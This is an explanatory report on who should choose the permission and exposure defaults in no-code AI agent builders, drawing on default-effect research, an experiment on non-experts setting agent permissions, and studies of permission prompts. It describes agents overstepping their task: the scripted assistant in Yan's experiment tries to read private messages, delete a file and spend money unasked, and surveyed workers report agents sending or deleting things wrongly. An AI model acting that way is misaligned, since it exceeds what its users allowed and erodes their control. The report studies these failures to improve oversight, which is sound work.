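# Who should set the defaults when non-experts build AI agents

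## Agents built by non-experts and the settings they inherit

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model receives instructions and a request, then outputs either an answer or a call to a tool, such as one that searches a folder, updates a record or sends an email. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next step. This repeats until the task is done or a limit stops it. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can act through its tools, so a mistake can delete a record.

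Building an agent used to take a programmer. With a no-code agent builder, a person describes the agent in ordinary language, picks data sources from a menu, signs in to them and presses a button to publish. The company that supplies the tool usually hosts the finished agent. Microsoft's *Application Card* describes one such tool, Microsoft Copilot Studio, as meant for people ranging from business analysts to developers. Its agents can start on a trigger, without anyone typing anything, and can connect to other companies' services, according to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Whitepaper*.

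A citizen builder is someone without professional software training who builds an agent or app, usually for their own work. Microsoft calls these people "makers". Security specialists call them "citizen developers", a term that the research firm Gartner introduced in 2009, according to OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software flaws. Some of these people do not know that they are building anything. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, describes a colleague who had never written code and asked Copilot to solve a problem in an Excel sheet. The answer was slightly wrong, and when the colleague asked how Copilot had reached it, Copilot showed them Python code.

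Every agent builder comes with settings, and each setting has a default, the value that applies when nobody changes it.

### How common these agents are

The firmest figure on adoption comes from Microsoft's security report *Cyber Pulse*, which states that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with Microsoft's low-code and no-code tools in the last 28 days of November 2025. Non-technical employees made many of these agents, according to Microsoft's announcement of the findings. The figure is based on Microsoft's own usage records, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. However, an agent counts as active after one exchange with one user or one run on its own, and a company needs only one such agent to be included in the 80%. Microsoft also has a stake in the figure, because it sells both the tools for building agents and Agent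 365, the product the report recommends for keeping them under control.

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reports that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 grew 15-fold in the year to March 2026, and 18-fold in large enterprises. That count also includes agents that professional developers made with one of Microsoft's toolkits.

Surveys differ widely on how many workers build agents. Clutch, a directory of business service providers, polled over 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. Tilo (2026) reports in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* that 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded, or about six in ten workers overall. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), from a company that sells AI training, found that only 13% of workers were building AI automations and fewer than 10% could even roughly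 define an agent in their own words. Poor understanding was less widespread in BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 11,749 white-collar workers, but 52% of respondents and 61% of those without managerial duties still had a limited understanding of what agents are.

So many workers cannot say what an agent is that survey counts of those who have built one probably include people who only saved a prompt or set up a simple chatbot. Clutch's 64% therefore looks high. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sampling but did not cover building agents. It found that 20% of employed adults said AI now handles at least one task that once went to a coworker or contractor. It seems safe to say that nearly every very large American company has some of these agents, but the share of workers who build them is uncertain and could be nearer one in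 eight than one in two.

Clutch also found that, among the people who had built an agent, 91% said it had access to company data and 49% said the same of employee or HR data. About three-quarters said they knew exactly what data their agent could reach. Clutch doubts this, since an agent with several connections may reach more than its builder realises.

### One agent, from first prompt to publication

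In this hypothetical case, Marta works in HR at a company with 900 staff and has never written code. She uses an invented agent builder whose defaults are all loose. Real products, including Copilot Studio, differ from it and from one another.

The ways in which her project can go wrong are well mapped. OWASP's top ten risks for citizen development are:

1. blind trust in whatever the platform produces
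2. account impersonation
3. authorisation misuse
4. leakage and mishandling of sensitive data
5. weak authentication and insecure connections
6. vulnerable or untrusted components
7. security misconfiguration
8. injection, where text from an attacker runs as a command
9. poor asset management, meaning apps that nobody tracks or owns
10. failures of logging and monitoring

OWASP illustrates each risk with mostly hypothetical scenarios, so the list is a better guide to how failures happen than to how often they do. Many of its references lead to Zenity, which sells security for these platforms and whose co-founder, Michael Bargury, reviewed the list.

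In her first prompt, Marta asks for an agent that answers staff questions about leave and benefits and updates people's addresses when they move. The tool drafts the agent's instructions and proposes a connection to the staff database. She accepts and, because the database requires a login, signs in with her own.

Marta has just settled whose login her agent uses, without seeing it as a choice. Her builder uses maker credentials, which means the agent keeps using her login whoever is talking to it. With end-user credentials, the agent would use the login of the person asking and could retrieve only what that person may see. Marta's job lets her see every salary in the company, so her agent can now fetch any of them for a trainee. OWASP describes the same arrangement under account impersonation, where an app contains one person's login and sends every user's query to the database in that person's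 name. End-user credentials are also risky. In another OWASP scenario, an app runs on its user's identity, and when an administrator opens it, it uses the administrator's powers to raise its author's privileges. For apps that many people will share, OWASP recommends a dedicated service account, a login that belongs to the application and has narrow rights. Marta would probably have to ask the IT department for one, and would first have to know that service accounts exist.

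**Which tools it may call.** The database connection offers reading, editing and deleting, all on by default. Marta's agent needs to look up leave balances and change addresses, but it doesn't need the delete tool or the salary table. In a similar example from OWASP, an analyst gives an app "read and write all data" access to a customer system, though the app needs only sales reports. The platform stores the analyst's access token, a reusable proof of login, indefinitely. A colleague then clones the app for another purpose. Months later, after the analyst has changed roles, several workflows still run on the same login.

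**Whether it asks before acting.** Marta's agent doesn't ask for approval before it acts. When the model outputs a call to change an address, the software runs it at once. In Clutch's survey, 49% of employees said their agent had sent something it should not have, and 42% said it had deleted or changed something it should not have. These are self-reports from a sample with the weakness already described, but an approval step is meant to catch this kind of error. Builders can also restrict only some actions. Igor Epshteyn, chief executive of the software company Coherent Solutions, suggested in Clutch's report that an agent could be allowed to draft an email but not to send it.

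**Who can open it.** When Marta presses publish, her builder creates a web address that works without a login so that colleagues can easily try the agent. Anyone outside the company who finds the address can try it too. OWASP's entry on misconfiguration describes a similar case, in which a platform generates a connection point for a web form and leaves it "publicly accessible without authentication" for the developer's convenience. Elsewhere, OWASP describes a person browsing a gallery of templates, where each click creates a live app with an outward-facing address. The apps stay up after the person forgets about them.

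**What the platform logs.** Marta's platform records the agent's database queries but discards the conversations. Every query runs under her login, so the log attributes 900 salary lookups to her, whoever asked for them. Logging more detail also has risks. OWASP warns that builders turn on detailed logging to find faults and then leave it on, which fills the log with confidential material. Full transcripts from an HR assistant would include questions about sick leave and pregnancy.

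The login, the tool list and the approval step are permission defaults, which determine what an agent may read or do and whether it must ask first. The audience at publication is an exposure default, which determines who can reach an agent, an app or its data. Logging is in neither category because it prevents nothing and only determines whether anyone can work out afterwards what happened.

Permission and exposure defaults also interact, so judging one in isolation can be a mistake. If the agent had used end-user credentials, opening it to the whole company would have shown employees only what they could already see. With maker credentials, the same audience setting lets all 900 of them see whatever Marta can see in the database.

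### The four parties

Four parties could have made Marta's agent safer. The platform vendor supplies the agent-building tool and chose its starting values. The deploying organisation is the employer or other body in whose name the agent runs. The administrator is the person in that organisation who can set rules for all its builders, if the vendor has supplied a control for this. The fourth party is Marta herself, the citizen builder.

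OWASP points out that many settings on these platforms apply app by app, not across the organisation's whole account, which leaves the decision with business users rather than an administrator. An administrator may also not know that an agent exists. A Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals put the share of employees who had used unsanctioned agents at 29%. In a small firm, the administrator, the owner and the builder may also be the same person.

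### Three meanings of "responsible"

People who agree that the vendor is responsible for an agent's settings may mean different things. They may mean that the vendor decides whether the agent uses the maker's login. They may mean that the vendor must explain to Marta, in words she can use, that the agent will use her login for every answer. Or they may mean that the vendor bears the consequences when a trainee reads the salary list.

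These duties can fall on different parties. A vendor may choose a default and explain it on a help page, while the employer pays for the harm. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a case in which the deploying organisation paid. An airline's chatbot misstated the bereavement policy, the airline refused to honour what the chatbot had promised, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02.

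### Shared responsibility

Cloud companies have a standard way of dividing these duties, called shared responsibility, which dates from the business of renting out computers. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, AWS looks after everything from the physical building up to the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer looks after the operating system they install, their applications, and the configuration of the firewall that AWS provides. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* leaves the customer responsible for data, endpoints (the devices people connect with), accounts and access management, whatever the service.

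The division of responsibility makes sense for a rented server, because the provider cannot know what the customer will run on it. It fits defaults badly, because although AWS supplies the firewall and the customer is responsible for configuring it, the firewall already has a configuration before the customer touches it. In Marta's case, the login and audience settings both fall under access management, so Microsoft's rule would make the customer responsible for them even though the vendor chose the starting values. In its guidance for AI services, Microsoft says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, and that a provider may choose to offer customers controls as configuration options. It also advises companies to start with finished products, which require the least expertise, and to leave custom models to organisations with deep knowledge. Under that advice,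 responsibility grows with skill, but a no-code builder gives a customer's duties to someone with no training in them.

CoSAI tries to be more precise by dividing an AI system into five layers and calling for exactly one accountable party for each component. In tables of this kind, the "responsible" party usually does the work and the "accountable" party answers for the result, which is different from paying compensation. CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems, and its definition of a developer is broad enough to cover Marta. But it also gives the companies behind agent platforms "primary responsibility" for safety controls around the use of tools. The framework therefore supports holding either Marta or the platform company accountable for a delete tool that is switched on by default.

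It also ties accountability to how independently an agent works. The application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour when a person approves each plan, but shares that accountability with the platform company when people step in only for exceptions. This sharing is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party. Under this scheme, whoever sets the approval default also helps decide who is accountable for the agent's errors.

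The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, likewise calls agent security a shared responsibility that requires developers, deployers and users each to make "deliberate choices". A default takes effect when the builder has not made such a choice.

### The argument and the main reply

The case for vendor responsibility is that people mostly keep the defaults they are given, and citizen builders lack the training to judge them. The vendor can judge them and can change a setting for every customer at once, whereas each employer would have to find and fix it separately. On this view, the vendor should choose safe starting values and be responsible for them.

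The main objection to vendors setting every default is that only the builder and the employer know what an agent is for. An agent that reads out the canteen menu can be open to everyone and never needs to ask permission, while one that edits staff records should be open to only a few people and needs someone to check its changes. If a vendor sets the same defaults for both, they will either restrict the canteen agent needlessly or leave the staff records exposed.

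## How strongly defaults shape choices: pensions, organ donation and bank overdrafts

The case for holding vendors responsible starts from the claim that people mostly keep the defaults they get. Economists and psychologists have tested this claim for more than twenty years, mainly on decisions unrelated to software. They use the term "default effect" to mean that more people end up with an option when it is the default than when they have to ask for it.

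### Joining a company pension

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared two groups of employees at a large American company. Those hired before a certain date had to sign up for the company's 401(k), the usual American workplace pension account. The company enrolled later hires automatically, paid 3% of their salary into a cautious money-market fund, and let them opt out or change the terms. Among comparable employees, 49% of the first group participated, compared with 86% of the second.

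The default also influenced how much people saved and which fund they used. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both the default 3% rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier hires had chosen. Some would presumably have saved more if the company had left them to sign up on their own. In a passage that Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes, Madrian and Shea describe simulations in which automatic enrolment could produce lower total savings after only a few years than a plan that makes employees decide.

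In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as offering to add 50% to whatever they saved. Because assignment was random, other changes happening at the same time cannot explain the difference, as they might in a before-and-after comparison at one company.

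### Registering as an organ donor

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published probably the best-known result on defaults. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents there were not organ donors unless they signed up, some that residents were donors unless they refused, and the rest had to choose with no default. Anyone could change their status with one click. Under the opt-in rule 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% with no default. Because the opt-out rate was close to the rate with no default, the opt-in rule accounted for most of the difference between the two rules.

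Johnson and Goldstein then looked at real registers in Europe. In four countries with an opt-in rule, the consent rate for organ donation ranged from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. In seven countries with an opt-out rule, it ranged from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. Persuasion had done little to close the gap. The Netherlands, a country of 15.8 million people, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, and its consent rate did not change.

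These percentages measure legal consent, and Austria's 99.98% includes everyone who has never thought about donating. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins complains that even eminent psychologists misread the chart, and quotes one who presents it as showing how many people are willing to donate.

Consent rates under opt-out and opt-in rules differed by nearly 60 percentage points, but the effect on donation was much smaller because families can object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default and organs may not match a patient. After allowing for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, an increase of about 16%. Another team found a larger difference across a wider set of countries, 16.9 against 10.8. A later review, *Does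 changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

An agent's permissions have a more direct effect than a donor register. Donation can also depend on relatives and surgeons, but if the default lets an agent read a salary table, it can do so without anyone else's agreement. The organ-donation figures still show why a default shouldn't be judged by how many people keep it. For example, nearly every builder might keep a logging setting even if it did nothing to make leaks smaller.

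### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why defaults shape choices. One is effort, since keeping the default takes none and changing it takes time or thought. Another is implied endorsement, where people take the default as advice from whoever set it. The last is the reference point. People treat the default as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

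Physical effort cannot fully explain the effect of defaults, because Johnson and Goldstein's participants needed only one click to switch. Mental effort is a more likely explanation. Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that the effect in Afghanistan came largely from the strain of thinking through different savings plans and from people's tendency to put off anything that is a burden now. There is also evidence that people treat defaults as endorsements, as the employees Madrian and Shea studied seem to have taken the company's choice of fund as investment advice.

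Marta, the HR worker in the earlier example, sees a screen that proposes her own login for the agent's database connection. Endorsement should be strong here, because she doesn't know the product and can reasonably assume that the vendor, which does, picked something sensible. Changing the setting may take only a click or two, but choosing well would take a lot of mental effort, because she would have to find out what a service account is. The reference point probably matters less at the start, when she has no agent to lose. It would matter more a month later, when her colleagues use the agent every day and removing its access to a table would feel like breaking it.

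A further reason, possibly stronger than all of these, is that people do not change a setting they do not know exists. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), a law professor's study of defaults that fail, lists this invisibility among the barriers to leaving a default. The organ-donation experiment put the choice in front of everyone who took part, whereas Marta never saw the login as a choice. The experiments may therefore understate how many people keep the default when a setting sits behind a menu.

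*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. Someone who builds an agent between meetings is closer to the hurried group. But more time at a permission screen would help less if the builder lacks the knowledge to make use of it.

### The size of the effect

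*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When the outcome was yes or no, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points on average.

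The default clearly worked in 46 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten and backfired in two. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation in results, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular setting.

To find out why results differed, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design would trigger the three mechanisms. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Ease made no measurable difference, but the experiments hardly varied it. Governments sometimes do. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

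Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, and this publication bias can push a pooled average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They advised caution because such checks are less reliable when results vary widely, as these did.

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a much broader analysis of nudges, techniques that steer people without taking any option away. They pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results were never published, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent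 effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

Defaults are only part of that data. They belong to the nudges that change the structure of a choice. Maier and colleagues' estimate for this group dropped from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that give people information or assistance, the evidence was against any average effect.

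Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism. This support is less independent than it seems, because they cite only the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for it. The two papers are also linked through Johnson, an author of the analysis, and Goldstein, an author of the critique. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* separately estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but it uses only 14 results and the range is wide, from 0.17 to 1.00.

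Other critics doubt that an average over all nudges means much. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to pooling such different studies, and Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that this was an important issue. In one of the pooled studies, people ate more when a cafeteria served bigger portions.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of published effects are positive. An average near zero would therefore require many unpublished negative effects. Correction methods reach that result by assuming that true effects are spread evenly around their average. If most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones, the same data would appear without any hidden failures. Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would hold up in exact repeats of the studies.

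Researchers still disagree. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, adjusted for publication bias in another set of studies and again found no evidence of an effect.

It would be rash to rely on 0.68 as the size of the default effect, but it would be a worse mistake to conclude that defaults do nothing. The pension results and the Afghan study don't depend on a corrected average of small experiments. The pension results come from large groups making real decisions, and the Afghan study assigned people at random.

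### What happens to savings over time

Enrolling people in a pension is only useful if they end up with more money, and the estimated gain has shrunk since the early research. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A calculation in the style of the early research put the gain at 2.6% of income, but their most complete estimate was 0.6%. Some of the same economists had produced earlier, higher figures, so the paper partly corrects their own work.

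Much of the gain disappeared because people who were not enrolled automatically caught up on their own. Some employees left their jobs before the employer's contributions became fully theirs, and departing employees cashed out 42% of their pension balances. Many also refused the yearly increases in contributions. In 21 plans where an increase was the default, 43% of employees accepted the first one and 29% accepted the third. An earlier study had found acceptance of about 85%.

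*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found the same fading in more than 100 American plans and a British survey. The gains were clear after 12 months but modest after 36, although automatic enrolment still made savings less unequal. Reuter, of Boston College, adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt.

People leave unsuitable defaults faster. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* describes a firm that enrolled staff at 12% of pay but matched only contributions above that level, which made 12% a poor choice. After a year, only a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate. Their incomes were about a third lower than expected from the usual link between pay and contributions, which suggests that people who find it hardest to make an active decision stay longest on a bad default.

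Savers have decades to correct a poor default, and they see it on every payslip. But a stranger can find an agent's open web address on the day the agent goes live, and Marta gets no monthly statement listing who has read the salary table. The fading of the pension effect therefore offers little reassurance about loose settings on agents. It is more relevant to tight settings, because people did tend to drop a default when they found it was costing them something every month.

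### How banks undid a protective default

In the pension studies, nobody was trying to talk employees out of the default, since employers and pension providers generally gain when more people save. Willis examined a default that regulators imposed on firms that gain when customers leave it.

American banks often let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card or at a cash machine, then charged a fee that averaged $27. Customers paid about $20 billion in such fees in 2009. At banks that one regulator studied, 14% of customers overdrew five or more times a year. They paid over 90% of all overdraft fees and were disproportionately poor and from minorities.

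In 2010 the rules changed so that, by default, banks could no longer charge for covering these payments. In practice they declined them, and customers who wanted the cover had to ask for it. The regulators expected people to stay with the default, citing the pension research. They also expected the banks to resist, so they required a clear act of consent, a separate notice describing the fees, and the same account terms for customers who said no.

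Banks made it easy to agree to overdraft coverage, with stamped reply cards and a button on the cash machine. Staff phoned customers who overdrew often, or approached them in the branch. Some banks blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no, which removed most of the default's effect because customers could no longer just do nothing. In one survey, almost half of the customers who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

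Banks also used the psychology of defaults to win consent. Because they could ask customers before the new rule took effect, they presented overdraft cover as something customers already had and were about to lose. One employee explained that nearly everyone would agree if told that signing up would keep their account exactly as it was. Customers' confusion also increased sign-ups. About two-thirds of those who signed up did so partly to avoid bounced cheques, which the rule did not affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a nonexistent fee for declined card payments.

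The banks' efforts worked best on the customers the rule was meant to protect. At a group of large banks, 15% of all accounts had signed up by the end of 2010, but the share was 45% among the heaviest users of overdrafts and reached 66% at the most successful banks. Community banks reported that 60% of all their accounts had signed up. By one estimate, total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, though that revenue includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not cover.

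Willis doubts that these customers simply wanted overdraft cover. In a 2012 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a card payment or cash-machine withdrawal did not believe they had agreed to the cover.

Willis calls a default like this "slippery" and names four conditions that make one fail: a firm has a strong reason to oppose it, the firm can reach customers, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty normally help a default stick, but they help whoever is presenting the choice, and here that was the bank.

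A protective default is therefore dependable only if the firm presenting it does not gain from its removal. The overdraft rule partly worked. At the large banks, most customers still had the protection at the end of 2010, including more than half of the heavy overdraft users, and some banks never pushed hard for consent. But the protection was weakest where the banks had the most to gain from removing it.

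Whether an agent platform's defaults resemble the pension case or the overdraft case depends on how the vendor makes its money. A vendor that charges by use earns more when an agent runs often and serves many people, and approval steps slow the agent down. A vendor that needs new customers wants a first agent to work within minutes, and every blocked connection makes that harder. But a leak can damage a vendor's reputation and drive away its large clients, whereas an overdraft fee did the bank little harm. Vendors therefore have mixed interests, which may differ from one setting to the next.

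Agent vendors also control more than the banks did. Regulators wrote the overdraft default and a model form to go with it, whereas an agent vendor usually chooses the default, words the warning and designs the button that turns the protection off. A restrictive default would have little effect if the vendor used the next screen to invite the builder to "unlock full functionality".

Willis expected similar trouble with a proposed rule to bar websites from tracking visitors without consent, because many sites profit from tracking and control the page where they would ask for consent. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, praised the article for this reason as a contribution to information privacy law.

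### From bank customers to people building agents

Some of the evidence suggests that the default effect would carry over to software, although pensions and overdrafts concern a person's own money and few of the people in these studies were configuring anything. In the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, the effect did not differ detectably between online and paper defaults, between laboratory and real-life settings, or between choices that benefited the chooser and choices that benefited somebody else. Defaults influenced purchases more than other decisions, perhaps because people hold weaker preferences about what they buy. Most citizen builders probably have no preference about how an agent logs in to a database.

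People also routinely accept defaults when they use computers. Columbia Business School, where Johnson works, gives the example of clicking "next" through a quick software installation. Johnson and Goldstein wrote that earlier studies had found large default effects in choices including internet privacy policies, insurance and pensions.

*Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* pooled 54 papers on what makes people reveal or withhold personal details. Only four of the 84 nudges in those papers were defaults, while 33 were cues, warnings or messages. Its overall results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a vendor changes a default.

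Professional programmers should be less inclined than Marta to take a default as advice, since they can judge some settings for themselves. But the other causes still apply to them. They may also leave a setting alone because they are in a hurry, and they cannot judge a setting they have not noticed.

People who sign up for overdraft cover pay the fees themselves and eventually see them on a statement. Even so, 90% of those who had paid a fee said they had overdrawn by mistake. When an agent exposes a salary table, by contrast, it harms the builder's colleagues, and the builder may never hear of it. Some bank customers had no idea they had signed up for cover, which is one more reason to doubt the builders in Clutch's survey who were sure what data their agent could reach.

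Builders are also probably more likely to keep loose defaults than tight ones, because they want to finish a job. If an agent works with more access than it needs, nothing prompts its builder to look at the settings again. A builder who sees an agent fail for lack of access has a reason to find the setting responsible and loosen it, perhaps by more than the task needs.

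## An experiment in which non-experts set an agent's permissions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to a citizen builder's situation than the pension and overdraft studies, in which nobody had to supervise software that acts for them. In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults through an online research panel and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The final sample of 113 people supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day.

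The assistant worked through 18 scripted actions as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Eleven were part of the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond it, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read the user's bank transactions, read their private messages and announce publicly that the user was travelling. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, without a label for overreach.

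### Three ways of giving permission

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

A second group of 44 people had help from a language model, which had compared each action with the task before the study began. The model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. It could not block actions itself.

The remaining 35 people set four standing rules before the day started, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead automatically ("allow"), ask first ("ask") or never do it ("never"). No option was preselected. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the four categories and ran without a prompt.

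The group that used standing rules blocked the least overreach, even though these rules sound like the best of the designs because people can think about them once, in advance, without an agent waiting for an answer.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
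| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for which actions people saw and in what order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for testing several differences at once, which makes a chance finding more likely. All three groups allowed nearly all the requested actions, so the stricter groups weren't simply refusing everything.

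The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time people spent writing them took up much of the time saved. The 13-second difference from approving everything could easily be due to chance.

### Most people chose to be asked

The 35 rule-writers made 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the rule-writers chose "ask" for all four categories.

Those rules sent 199 overreach actions to the person to decide, and people approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. People had therefore explicitly approved nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead. All but two of the rule-writers approved at least one.

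"Ask" was a reasonable choice for some categories. An agent barred from all spending cannot pay for a ride to the airport, and "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. But every action in the private-information category was overreach. People could not know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for that category. When the prompts arrived, they approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages.

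Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulation, everyone answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to the matching question, then set an "ask" rule and was prompted to approve or reject the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

It is unclear why rule-writers approved more often than the other groups. They saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and their "never" rules had already removed the strictest decisions, which would raise their approval rate. That cannot explain the gap in overall blocking, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't collect reasons.

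Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A builder's confidence in an agent's settings is therefore poor evidence that the settings work.

### Limits of the experiment

Yan is the study's only author. The assistant was a simulation with no real money or messages, and people may guard their own bank records more closely than those of a character in a script. The participants came from a panel of paid testers and finished in about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how people behave after months of prompts.

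Assignment to the groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was too small. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of those people were in the standing-rules group.

The participants were also supervising an agent, whereas Marta is building one that other people will use. Nobody in the study chose a login, connected a database or decided who could open the agent.

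No group started with settings that a vendor had chosen, so the experiment cannot show whether a vendor's default protects people better than a builder's own choice, or how many people would keep a strict default.

The script allows a rough calculation of the effect of firmer settings. A "never" rule in all four categories would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the eleven requested actions. If the reviewing model had blocked every action it judged doubtful, it would have stopped all seven cases and only three requested actions. A "never" rule for private information alone would have stopped two cases of overreach without stopping any requested actions. These figures come from one invented day, and real software would also have to recognise which category an action belongs to. When Yan tested a model on that task, a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it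 should have stopped.

### Earlier evidence from Android phones

Phone users had the same trouble with permission requests more than a decade ago. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, covers a period when Android users saw a list of an app's requested permissions just before installing it, and could accept the whole list or cancel.

In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

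Even fewer people understood the permissions. Only eight of 302 correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. When Felt and colleagues asked 25 people whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, nine were right, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. To know that an app can't send messages, a person has to know that sending them requires a separate permission and notice that it is missing from the list. Marta would have the same difficulty working out what her agent cannot reach.

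Later versions of Android ask for permissions while the app is running, when the reason for a request is easier to see. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions on their own phones for 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall. They refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones, so people do distinguish between requests when they see them in context.

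But people refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation, compared with 15.4% of those without one. App makers write these explanations, and earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that many were incorrect. App makers can influence people's answers through their wording, as banks can with overdraft notices.

### Professionals also click through prompts

Lack of training cannot be the whole problem, because programmers approve requests without much thought too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little, but Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.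 Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. In August 2026 it made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. But that does not easily explain the fall in refusals over a session, since the environment stayed the same throughout.

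Claude Code users do push back on bigger questions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People can judge a plan against what they wanted, and they are asked to approve plans far less often than commands.

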